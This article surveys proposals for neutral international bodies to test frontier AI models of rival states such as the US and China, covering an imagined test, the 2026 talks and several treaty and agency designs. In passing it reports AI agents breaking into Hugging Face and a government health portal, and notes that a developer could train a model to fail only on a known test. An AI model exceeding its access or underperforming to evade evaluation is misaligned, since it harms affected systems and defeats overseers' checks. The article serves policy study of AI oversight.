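# Neutral international bodies for testing the frontier AI models of rival states

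## What a neutral testing body would do, and why rivals might want one

A neutral testing body for artificial intelligence (AI) would examine the most capable AI models of two rival states and report to both on whether those models have become dangerous. Neither state would control it. No such body exists as of December 2026. Such a body is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material in states that do not trust one another's claims about it.

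A neutral testing body is meant to address a problem between rival states, at present mainly the United States and China. Each government might accept a limit on its own AI development, or a duty to warn the other about a dangerous model, if it could check whether the other was keeping to the same terms. The direct way to check is to examine the other's models. Neither government is likely to allow that, because a rival that can examine a model closely enough can often copy it or learn to build one as good.

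### Models, tests and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer for its user, so people have to test it to find out what harm it could do, because they cannot infer this from its purpose. The results of training are stored in the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that fits on ordinary storage drives. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable chips and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The owner may never notice a theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector who leaves with a copy of the weights has the model itself, a risk that does not arise when inspectors count missiles.

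Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, so anyone can test them. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. States have difficulty testing a rival's closed models like these, and any model that a developer has finished but not yet released.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate a model for cyberattack, testers can give it a simulated company network and a goal, such as reading a protected file, then count how many of its attempts succeed. A capability threshold is an agreed level of performance at which a model counts as dangerous or some duty begins. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers pass each successive threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It favours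 setting the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), and OpenAI calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity might be fairly easy to compare across laboratories if they all used the same text, but it tracks general ability, so a government worried about cyberattacks would still want a specific test for them.

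### When a tester would change a rival's choice

Whether a neutral tester is worth having depends on what each state wants. Suppose, as a toy example, that a state values both sides holding back at 3, both racing at 1, racing while the rival holds back at 2, and holding back while the rival secretly races at 0. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that the rival is holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so the state does better to hold back only if *p* is above one half.

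If the last outcome is much worse, −6 instead of 0, because the loser of such a race might never recover, then restraint is worth 9*p* − 6, and *p* has to exceed seven eighths. Ordinary intelligence work may raise *p* above one half, but seven eighths is hard to reach when the evidence consists of files on a private company's servers. A credible tester could raise *p* that far.

A tester does not help in a version of the sum where the −6 goes back to 0 and racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p* and restraint 3*p*, so the state races however sure it is that its rival will show restraint. Some of President Trump's remarks fit this version rather well. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year,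 and that he was "not looking to open it up". A neutral body would not address the refusal to brake, but it would partly meet the objection to opening up, because China would receive findings about American models and no access to them.

A duty to warn is less demanding than a limit, and a state that does not intend to slow down may still want to be warned of dangers. The US-funded broadcaster VOA recounts two cases from 2026. In the first, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. In the second, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a similar complaint about China, referring to "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI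 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Private developers face a similar problem with one another. OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. In September 2026 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, a pause that it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone is in the same position as the state that scores 0 in the sums above.

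### An imagined test from start to finish

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed on a single rule about cyberattacks. Before a developer in either state releases a frontier model, a neutral body tests the model against a simulated company network. If the model takes full control of the network without human help in at least 30% of its attempts, it reaches the threshold. Its home state, the state whose law governs the developer, must then warn the other state and keep the model off the market until the developer adds safeguards. The rule and the figure are invented for illustration. A developer in A has just finished a model.

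The developer notifies the body and submits the model. The company did not sign the agreement between A and B, and an international organisation has no police to make it comply, so A needs its own law requiring the company to submit the model. The verdict also depends on the company submitting the model it means to sell, since it could hand in a weaker one.

Testing takes place at a secured site in A, on computers with no outside connection, so that the weights never leave the country and perhaps never leave the developer's building. The body's staff bring in the simulated network, run the model against it and take out only their results. Choosing the staff is difficult because A will suspect anyone from B of spying, while B will suspect a team approved by A of testing too leniently. Many specialists who know frontier models well enough to test them also work, or used to work, for developers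 in A or B. How much the staff can learn depends on their access, which could range from typing requests into the finished product to switching off its safeguards and retraining it.

Somebody also has to choose the tests, and whoever designs the simulated network decides in effect which attacks matter. If the developer sees the design beforehand, it can train the model to do badly only on that network. If B's security services supply the design, A may learn from it which weaknesses B knows how to exploit, so B has a reason to hold back its best material.

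Then the staff have to reach a conclusion. Suppose the model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, which is exactly 30% and puts it over the line. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 25%, below the line, would still succeed at least 6 times about 38% of the time by luck. With 200 attempts, the chance of such a false alarm drops to about 6%. The agreement therefore has to settle how many attempts to pay for, how to treat a result near the line, and whether the staff announce a conclusion or give the two governments the data to draw their own.

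Finally, both governments receive the same report. The shortest version is a threshold verdict, which states only whether the model is above or below the threshold. This reveals very little about A's model, but B has to trust that the body is competent. A longer report could include detailed findings, such as scores, methods and transcripts of the attempts. B's experts could then check the work, but they would also learn how good A's best model is, and the transcript of a successful attack would show how to carry one out.

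If the verdict is "above", A must warn B and hold the model back. Under a rule of reciprocity, a developer in B goes through the same procedure, with the same tests and access, when its next model is ready. Either state may refuse a test or reject a finding, so the agreement must also set out what happens then.

### Other ways to look at a rival's models

In party-on-party inspection, treaty states send their own nationals into each other's facilities, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. In the imagined test, B's engineers would work inside A's laboratory, and the engineers best able to judge a frontier model would also learn the most from a visit. In institutional inspection, the inspectors work for an international organisation such as the IAEA. A neutral testing body would follow that pattern, and its staff would owe their duty to the organisation, not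 to a government.

A state can also test its rival's public models without permission. This costs little, and it may be enough for a model with published weights. But a foreign tester can use a closed model only as the product on sale, with its safeguards in place. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports what Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about the attack on his company. He said his team tried to use closed American models to defend the company, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open model from China. A foreign government testing the same products would meet the same refusals, and it would have trouble telling a model that cannot carry out an attack from one whose safeguards block it. It also could not test models that are still in the laboratory.

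An auditor hired by the developer may get much more access. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and agrees the terms on which any findings are published. Even an excellent audit may leave the rival state with no right to see it and no particular reason to believe it.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China held several rounds of talks on AI risk in the autumn of 2026, but they have announced nothing that would create a common testing body. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in late September. China's commerce ministry then said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

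The proposal became an agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week. The White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). SI is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same elements but calls the subject artificial intelligence.

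Unlike a test, an incident channel depends on each government to report on its own developers, and only once something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the work would probably need dedicated technical staff. A state that had done all this would have some of what a testing agreement requires.

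The official statement closest to the subject came on 10 November, when Bessent said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In such an exchange, each side describes how it tests its own models. That could be useful groundwork, since two governments could hardly share a tester if they had incompatible ideas of what a test is. But neither would learn how any of the other's models had performed.

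Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said that guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a positive thing. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

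More details came out the next day, all from the American side. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Straits Times' report of what Bessent said Shenzhen had achieved does not mention the exchange of testing practices he had expected ten days earlier.

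This may be about as much cooperation as US-China relations allow. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, took this view after the September summit, VOA reported. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

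Other governments have asked for more. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments. The United Nations and Barbados arranged a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for 23 November, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Euronews published *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) a day later.

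The two states whose models matter most have reservations about where these appeals lead. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presents it as a way to share the technology. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not be used to deny technology to others. A testing body that could keep a model off the market would also have to overcome that suspicion.

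## Designs for an agency that tests the models itself

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" began in mid-2023 and came from academics, companies, the UN Secretary-General and the Pope, among others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that nobody had a substantive proposal behind the phrase at the time. A few authors have since specified who would test which models and what would happen after the tests. They mostly give the international body less testing to do than the nuclear comparison suggests. Of the three detailed designs, only a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has an agency's own officials test the models.

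### A consortium that accredits the testers

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists six outside organisations known to evaluate frontier models for risks to whole societies. If developers can choose freely among such evaluators, the evaluators may compete by being lenient. To prevent this, the paper proposes a consortium of developers and evaluators that would decide who tests what, set standards and advise governments.

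A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model, and the consortium would sort the application mainly by the amount of computation planned. For a model at the frontier, evaluators would test throughout training and keep attacking the model to find abilities nobody had predicted. For a model at a scale evaluators already know, the tests would be as strict, but the open-ended search could stop. The consortium would assign each kind of risk to an evaluator accredited for it, and each evaluator would file a report recommending approval or rejection. The consortium might also fix the prices and hide the evaluators' names from the developer, so that evaluators would not lose future work by recommending rejection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that evaluators could stay anonymous in such a small field.

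If an evaluator found a dangerous ability, the consortium would alert other evaluators and developers, as security researchers do when they discover software flaws. It would then coordinate a response, such as a pause in which every developer with a similar model stops training or selling it. The consortium could not force anyone to pause. It would follow the example of the private bodies that certify organic food, which rely on governments to enforce their decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a country that lets a dangerous model through might endanger its neighbours, unlike one that lets in falsely labelled organic food.

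The consortium is an accreditation body, designed to stop developers from shopping for lenient testers. It does not plan to inspect models itself, because it would lack the capacity and because of concerns about transparency. Convincing a hostile government is a different task, and the proposal covers it only briefly. The proposal does not specify whether developers would vote, who would pay, where the testing would happen or whether governments would see the evaluators' reports.

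### National institutes first, international inspectors last

Belfield's International AI Agency is closer to the IAEA. It would have the same double mandate, to spread the benefits of a technology and to check that states develop it safely. But it would grow out of national regulation, and the first testers would be the AI safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 onwards. Developers would notify their own government of any training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training. The national institute would test the model, and the regulator could eventually refuse to let the developer release it. The agency would take shape in five phases:

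1. National institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models. Belfield expected this to happen in 2025, with GPT-5 and its competitors.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and agree on how to run particular evaluations.
3. Governments turn that shared practice into common standards at international AI summits, perhaps with a permanent secretariat.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance. At first it might only check that companies have published the safety policies they promised, and later it could monitor chips remotely.
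5. The agency tries out audits at data centres, for example by opening randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

Belfield adds that states might in time let the agency's auditors run evaluations at data centres to check whether "facilities and processes" meet the standards. The auditors would be inspecting the site, while the national institute would apparently still judge the model itself. The institute would share its results with partner governments and probably publish them with some details removed. Belfield does not say what the agency would report. He places it on a spectrum with proposals to certify states instead of models, and it seems closer to those proposals than its name suggests.

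A state that failed to meet the standards would lose access to advanced chips, because states in a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would refuse to export large quantities to it. Chips go out of date quickly, so a state that is cut off soon falls behind. This could work well on importers such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. It would do less to restrain the two main rivals, since the United States and its allies control the supply and China is already under export controls. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to get the controls loosened.

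China might not be a member, however. Belfield cites general antagonism with the United States, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and American fear of espionage as obstacles. He thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. Such an agency might do useful work, but China would have no reason to regard it as neutral.

The phases could also take a long time. The IAEA settled its standard inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so an AI agency that moved at the same pace would miss at least six generations before it had a settled right to inspect.

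### MIRI's treaty and its Article XIII

MIRI's researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do it safely. One version of their draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025).

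Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers may do smaller runs freely. These limits are very low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid training it again. Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is a hundred times higher than MIRI's ban. Nobody could lawfully train a new frontier model from scratch, so the agency would test the models still allowed, including older frontier models that a developer has trained a little further.

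Under Article XIII, the agency "may require evaluations and other tests" of any model from a declared training run within the limits, using methods it chooses. Its officials run the tests at agency sites or at data centres that the agency monitors. The treaty does not specify how often they must test or which models they must test first.

The stated purpose of the tests is to show whether the limits on computation and research need to change. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, so at that rate a developer could match it within the limit after about fifteen months. The treaty bans most of the research behind this trend, but the drafters expect some progress to continue. They also note that new prompting methods can make an old model perform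 much better, so a reassuring test result may not stay true.

States would learn rather little from the tests. The agency "may" tell their officials which tests it ran and "may" give them a summary of the results, so no state has a right to either. The treaty does not specify whether the summary would cover only whether a model crossed a threshold or include more detail. A state can access a model it did not train only if the owner agrees.

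Under the treaty, a state must give the agency copies of a model on request, both during and at the end of training, so the agency could come to hold the weights of models from both rivals. This would make it a target for any intelligence service. The treaty promises "robust security practices" but leaves the details to an unwritten annex.

#### The secrecy clause and the emergency exception

Article XIII allows one exception to this confidentiality. The agency may share detailed information with states or the public if its Director-General judges that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. The drafters acknowledge that this power is in tension with the duty to protect secrets, and they respond by citing Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, which the website's page for *Article XIII* also quotes. Under that clause, the Director General and staff "shall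 not disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency".

The clause restricts what individual people may reveal. Its opening condition seems to let them use a secret in the agency's own work, for instance by reporting it to a superior. Scher and colleagues argue that the clause has not stopped the IAEA from publishing regular and detailed reports. That is a fair reply to the worry that an agency has to choose between secrecy and publication. The clause is a weaker precedent for the emergency power, because it does not let the head of the IAEA release a company's secrets when the danger is great enough.

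The test for using the power is also odd because the word "may" means it requires little certainty, yet it covers only the danger of human extinction. If officials found that a model could shut down a country's electricity grid, the Director-General might have no clear authority to give that country the details.

#### What changed between the two versions

Article XIII is practically the same in both versions, but the institutions around it are very different:

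- **Control of the agency.** The website's version has a council of 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. It decides most questions by majority. In the November paper the council starts with two members, the United States and China, which must agree on any new step and can each veto the agency's decisions.
- **Training data.** On the website, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and then informs all parties. In the paper, it shares the information with the United States and China as a matter of course.
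- **Approval of training.** On the website, the agency's staff review a planned run. The paper adds inspectors from the United States and China, who must be physically present at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse.

The last two changes remove much of the caution in Article XIII. Under the paper's rules, Chinese inspectors would check the training code of an American developer, and American inspectors would do the same in China, although neither could take data away. This party-on-party inspection would probably reveal more about how to build a model than a summary of test results would. Scher and colleagues propose it because they believe the two countries will insist on checking for themselves.

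The changes also affect what happens after a bad result. If monitoring finds a worrying ability, the agency can order the developer to pause the training run, or a whole class of runs. The Director-General can also immediately lower the training limits for thirty days. In the paper's version, however, the developer's home state can veto the pause if it sits on the council. If the agency found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, China could veto the pause, and the United States could respond by refusing to approve China's next large run. The emergency disclosure may be harder to block, since a veto after publication would have no effect.

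The treaty's harsher measures, which include sanctions, the loss of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, apply to violations. A developer who declares a lawful training run and ends up with a dangerous model has not committed one. The violation MIRI fears most is secret training. Article XIII covers only declared runs, so the treaty deals with secret ones by monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips running continuously at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

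### A UN unit that laboratories would invite in

In a July 2026 article for PassBlue, Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme, made a much smaller proposal. He argued that the UN studies the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build and test it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories. Accascina asked why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

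Accascina asks the UN to set up a small standing evaluation unit under its current reform programme, using resources it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would then invite the laboratories to extend to this unit the agreements they already have in London and Washington. Accascina thinks the laboratories would gain a credential to show governments and customers elsewhere, and might avoid a patchwork of separate national deals.

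The unit could start soon because it needs no treaty, but a laboratory could turn down the invitation without penalty. Accascina does not say where the unit would test, who would read its findings or what would happen if it found something alarming. He also names no agreement that a Chinese developer could extend. His unit would mainly serve countries that have no testers of their own. He concedes that neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in letting a multilateral body into its laboratories.

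### The shared argument and its weak points

These authors want different things, from a permanent UN office to a halt in AI development, but they argue for an international body from much the same premises.

These designs all assume that a frontier model can endanger people outside its home state, so other governments have a stake in what it can do. Critics of the IAEA comparison reply that in 1957 the major powers agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons, but they do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield answers that governments already treat frontier AI as a security problem, and that evaluations will supply the missing evidence. This is sensible if national institutes test first, since otherwise states would have to create the agency before they had the evidence for it. But the early evidence would then come from institutes that the rival state does not trust.

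The case also requires that tests can find the danger, which is probably its weakest premise. Some of the doubt comes from the designers themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it unlikely that any one organisation could run a complete and reliable set of evaluations, so they want several evaluators for each frontier model. A single agency would lose that protection unless it employed competing teams. Scher and colleagues say that the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They therefore mainly limit computation, and use tests to check whether the limits are low enough. If they are right, a clean result from a neutral testing body would be only modest evidence of safety.

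Such an agency also depends on the claim that someone other than the developer has to do the testing. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2023 that a company's own teams are best placed to evaluate its models' capabilities, partly because an unreleased model may contain parts that outsiders have never seen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this argument hollow, since states admit IAEA inspectors to very sensitive sites. The developer's staff do know the model best, but a rival government has the least reason to believe them. Scher and colleagues raise a harder problem. They predict that the United States and China will each want their own analysis anyway, which would make the agency less useful because both of its main clients would be repeating its work.

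An international staff must also be able to examine a model without revealing its secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI developers have at least as much to lose. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest data centres and a random sample of their equipment. That may work for checking chips, but evaluating a model requires running it.

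Belfield argues that training is very physical, in reply to critics who say the nuclear comparison fails from the start because inspectors cannot count or seal software. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. This answers the worry about secret training, at least while training needs resources on that scale, but it does not show that the model a developer submits is the one it trained. MIRI's treaty narrows that gap by letting the agency demand copies of the model from the middle of training, though this means handing over the weights.

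Someone also has to act on the agency's findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the consortium they propose could become a standards body that nobody obeys, or a lobby for the developers it is meant to check. To enforce findings, Belfield proposes withholding chips, which would mainly affect countries that import them. MIRI instead proposes a pause order, which the United States and China could veto.

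The last premise is that rivals have done this before. Accascina points out that an agency for nuclear inspection looked politically impossible in 1953 and was operating by 1957. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which later gave the IAEA most of its inspection work, requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow were largely agreeing to inspections of other countries. The two leading AI powers would have to accept much more, because the agency would test their own models.

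### The designs compared

| | Consortium, 2023 | International AI Agency, 2024 | MIRI treaty, November 2025 version | UN evaluation unit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Accredit evaluators, set standards, coordinate responses | Set standards, monitor compliance, spread benefits | Prevent superintelligence | Evaluate models before release |
| Members | Developers and evaluators; voting rights **unspecified** | States, probably without China | Any state; the United States and China govern | The UN and willing laboratories; role of states **unspecified** |
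| Who tests the model | Accredited evaluators | National institutes | Agency officials | The unit's staff |
| What triggers a test | A developer's application to train | National rules, from 10²⁶ FLOP; trigger for agency inspections **unspecified** | The agency's decision, for any declared run; frequency **unspecified** | A planned release; choice of models **unspecified** |
| Where | **Unspecified** | Data centres for inspections; site of model tests **unspecified** | Agency sites or monitored data centres | **Unspecified** |
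| Who sees results | Other evaluators and developers, if there is a danger; governments' access **unspecified** | Partner governments, probably the public; agency's own reports **unspecified** | The agency; states may get a summary, and more in an emergency | **Unspecified** |
| After a bad result | A coordinated response, perhaps a pause; enforcement **unspecified** | The national regulator may block release; states that break the standards lose chip imports | A pause order or lower training limits, subject to veto | **Unspecified** |
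| Who pays | **Unspecified** | **Unspecified** | The United States and China | Existing UN resources; later costs **unspecified** |

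## Designs that certify national regulators or link national institutes

An agency that tests models itself can work only if the United States and China let international officials into their developers' data centres. Other designs avoid this by leaving testing to the home state. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body checks whether a state's regulator applies agreed rules, but does not examine models itself. In a looser arrangement, national testing institutes compare their methods and sometimes test a model together. A network of this kind already exists, but China is not a member.

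### Certifying the regulator

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies or models. It would work roughly like this:

1. States with leading AI industries set up domestic regulators and help other states to do the same.
2. A group of states creates the IAIO, which agrees minimum standards with those regulators. In one version, every state must license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
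3. Each state writes the standards into its own law. The developer or a third party evaluates each model, and the national regulator licenses it.
4. The IAIO audits the state. It checks that the law matches the standards and that the regulator can reliably enforce it, then grants or refuses a certificate.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

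Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that adopt the trade bans. Usually, each state has to find the political will to punish an offender and would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, punishment is the default, and a state has to change its own law to avoid taking part. But if one large market left, others might follow, and the bans could become voluntary again.

The import ban looks hard to apply because a customs officer cannot easily tell which model helped to design a car, whereas an aviation authority can turn away a foreign airline. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that trade controls would have to develop further.

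### The aviation and shipping audits

The IAIO borrows from three existing bodies. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes how well the state complies with ICAO standards. Other states then act on the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they were issued under rules at least as strict as ICAO's.

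The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and ports elsewhere may detain or refuse ships from a state that fails to comply. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, also checks whether a state's authorities get results. The IAIO would probably do the same, since a regulator can have good laws and not enforce them.

Trager and colleagues cite the record of these regimes as a reason for optimism. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft also improved greatly, so the fall is weak evidence of the audits' effect. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which is better evidence that audits can change what regulators do.

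An audit can also lead to help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

### Why the proposal covers only civilian AI

Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They start with civilian AI because private companies build most of the leading models. In 2022, US companies invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the US government. Governments were also discussing domestic rules for companies, so extending them internationally seemed feasible. Trager and colleagues did not want to delay civilian rules until states agreed on arms control, which is slow and often fails.

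This is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves a large loophole when the states are rivals. A state could keep a dangerous model outside the rules by having its army commission it.

### When the regulator's own state is the suspect

A state with a weak aviation regulator has good reason to accept help from auditors, because it is often short of money or skill and its own citizens are on the planes. An AI audit might lack this advantage. A state in an AI race may have a capable regulator and tell it to approve a model that breaks the rules. The auditors would find the right laws, trained staff and tidy files, but they could not check the files against the model, because the design gives them no access to it.

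In the harsher of the earlier calculations, a state needed to be seven-eighths sure that its rival was holding back. Suppose the state starts out 50% sure, and that an honest rival always passes the audit. If a cheating rival passes with probability *c*, a pass raises the state's confidence to 1/(1 + *c*), which is only about 56% when *c* is 80%. To raise it to seven eighths, the audit would have to catch at least six out of seven cheats. An audit of laws and procedures seems unlikely to catch a competent government that often.

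Trager and colleagues offer partial remedies. The IAIO could keep a register of advanced chips and their owners, which would help it judge whether a state's account of its data centres is accurate. A suspicious state could assess its rival's regulator itself, as the FAA assesses foreign aviation regulators alongside ICAO. Or states could make trade depend on outside inspection of the companies, though Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial and warn that it might make the IAIO's own certificate less desirable. Outside inspection would also bring back the foreign inspectors that certification was supposed to avoid.

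Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's inspections to a lift company's regular checks. He said a notice that the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not have "the same credibility". They use the remark to support having the IAIO monitor companies for states that ask. They expect the United States and China to rely on their own regulators, so the two states most likely to suspect each other would each inspect their own companies.

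The trade penalty is also weaker between the US and China. American AI companies officially refuse Chinese users, and China has not approved any American model for use there (MacCarthy 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*), so neither country's AI companies would lose as much of the other's market as an airline would. The threat of losing customers in third countries might matter more.

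### What certification saves in secrecy

The best argument for certification is that it would require states to reveal less. The national regulator would deal with the developers and the IAIO would deal with the regulator, which Trager and colleagues say would act as a "firewall". They argue that secrets would probably spread if an international body examined the leading companies, because a serious safety check requires knowledge of how developers build their models. If Washington and Beijing would accept certification but refuse a stronger arrangement, certification could do more good despite being weaker.

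Some secrets could still leak through the standards. Suppose a developer in state A finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. The IAIO's licensing threshold is then too high, but state A cannot explain why without revealing that the method exists. It could recommend a lower threshold without giving a reason, much as states pass intelligence to the IAEA without naming their sources. Trager and colleagues think a recommendation without a reason would be less persuasive, and that leading states would sometimes prefer to say nothing.

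Whether the saving is worth it depends on the rule. If the rule is that models must not help terrorists make a biological weapon, both states want it kept for their own sake, so each mainly needs to know that the other's regulator is competent. An audit can show that. But a state may gain by breaking a limit on models that are useful for attacking its rival, so the rival needs evidence about the model itself.

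### No clear regulator to certify

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states already have regulators for the IAIO to audit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington and Beijing, meaning that the officials who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the ones with the power to act on the results.

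In the United States, most of the government's testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which relies on voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. Its political position is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month set up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and asked developers for up to 30 days of access before release, but participation is voluntary. Because the benchmark is secret, an international auditor would struggle to check it against an agreed standard.

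The US government can block a model by other means, such as the export controls it used to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. MacCarthy calls such controls a de facto licensing regime. A certifier would still have trouble finding a settled procedure for turning a test result into a decision.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments before companies offer generative AI services. China designed these assessments to control content, but MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt them to safety. Asia Society is more doubtful. It finds that authority is spread across ministries, including those for industry, planning, science, public security and state security, and that no body both specialises in frontier risks and has authority across these areas. China may be nearer to having a licensing system, and the United States has closer working ties between government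 testers and developers, but neither has the complete regulator that the IAIO would certify.

### The network of national institutes

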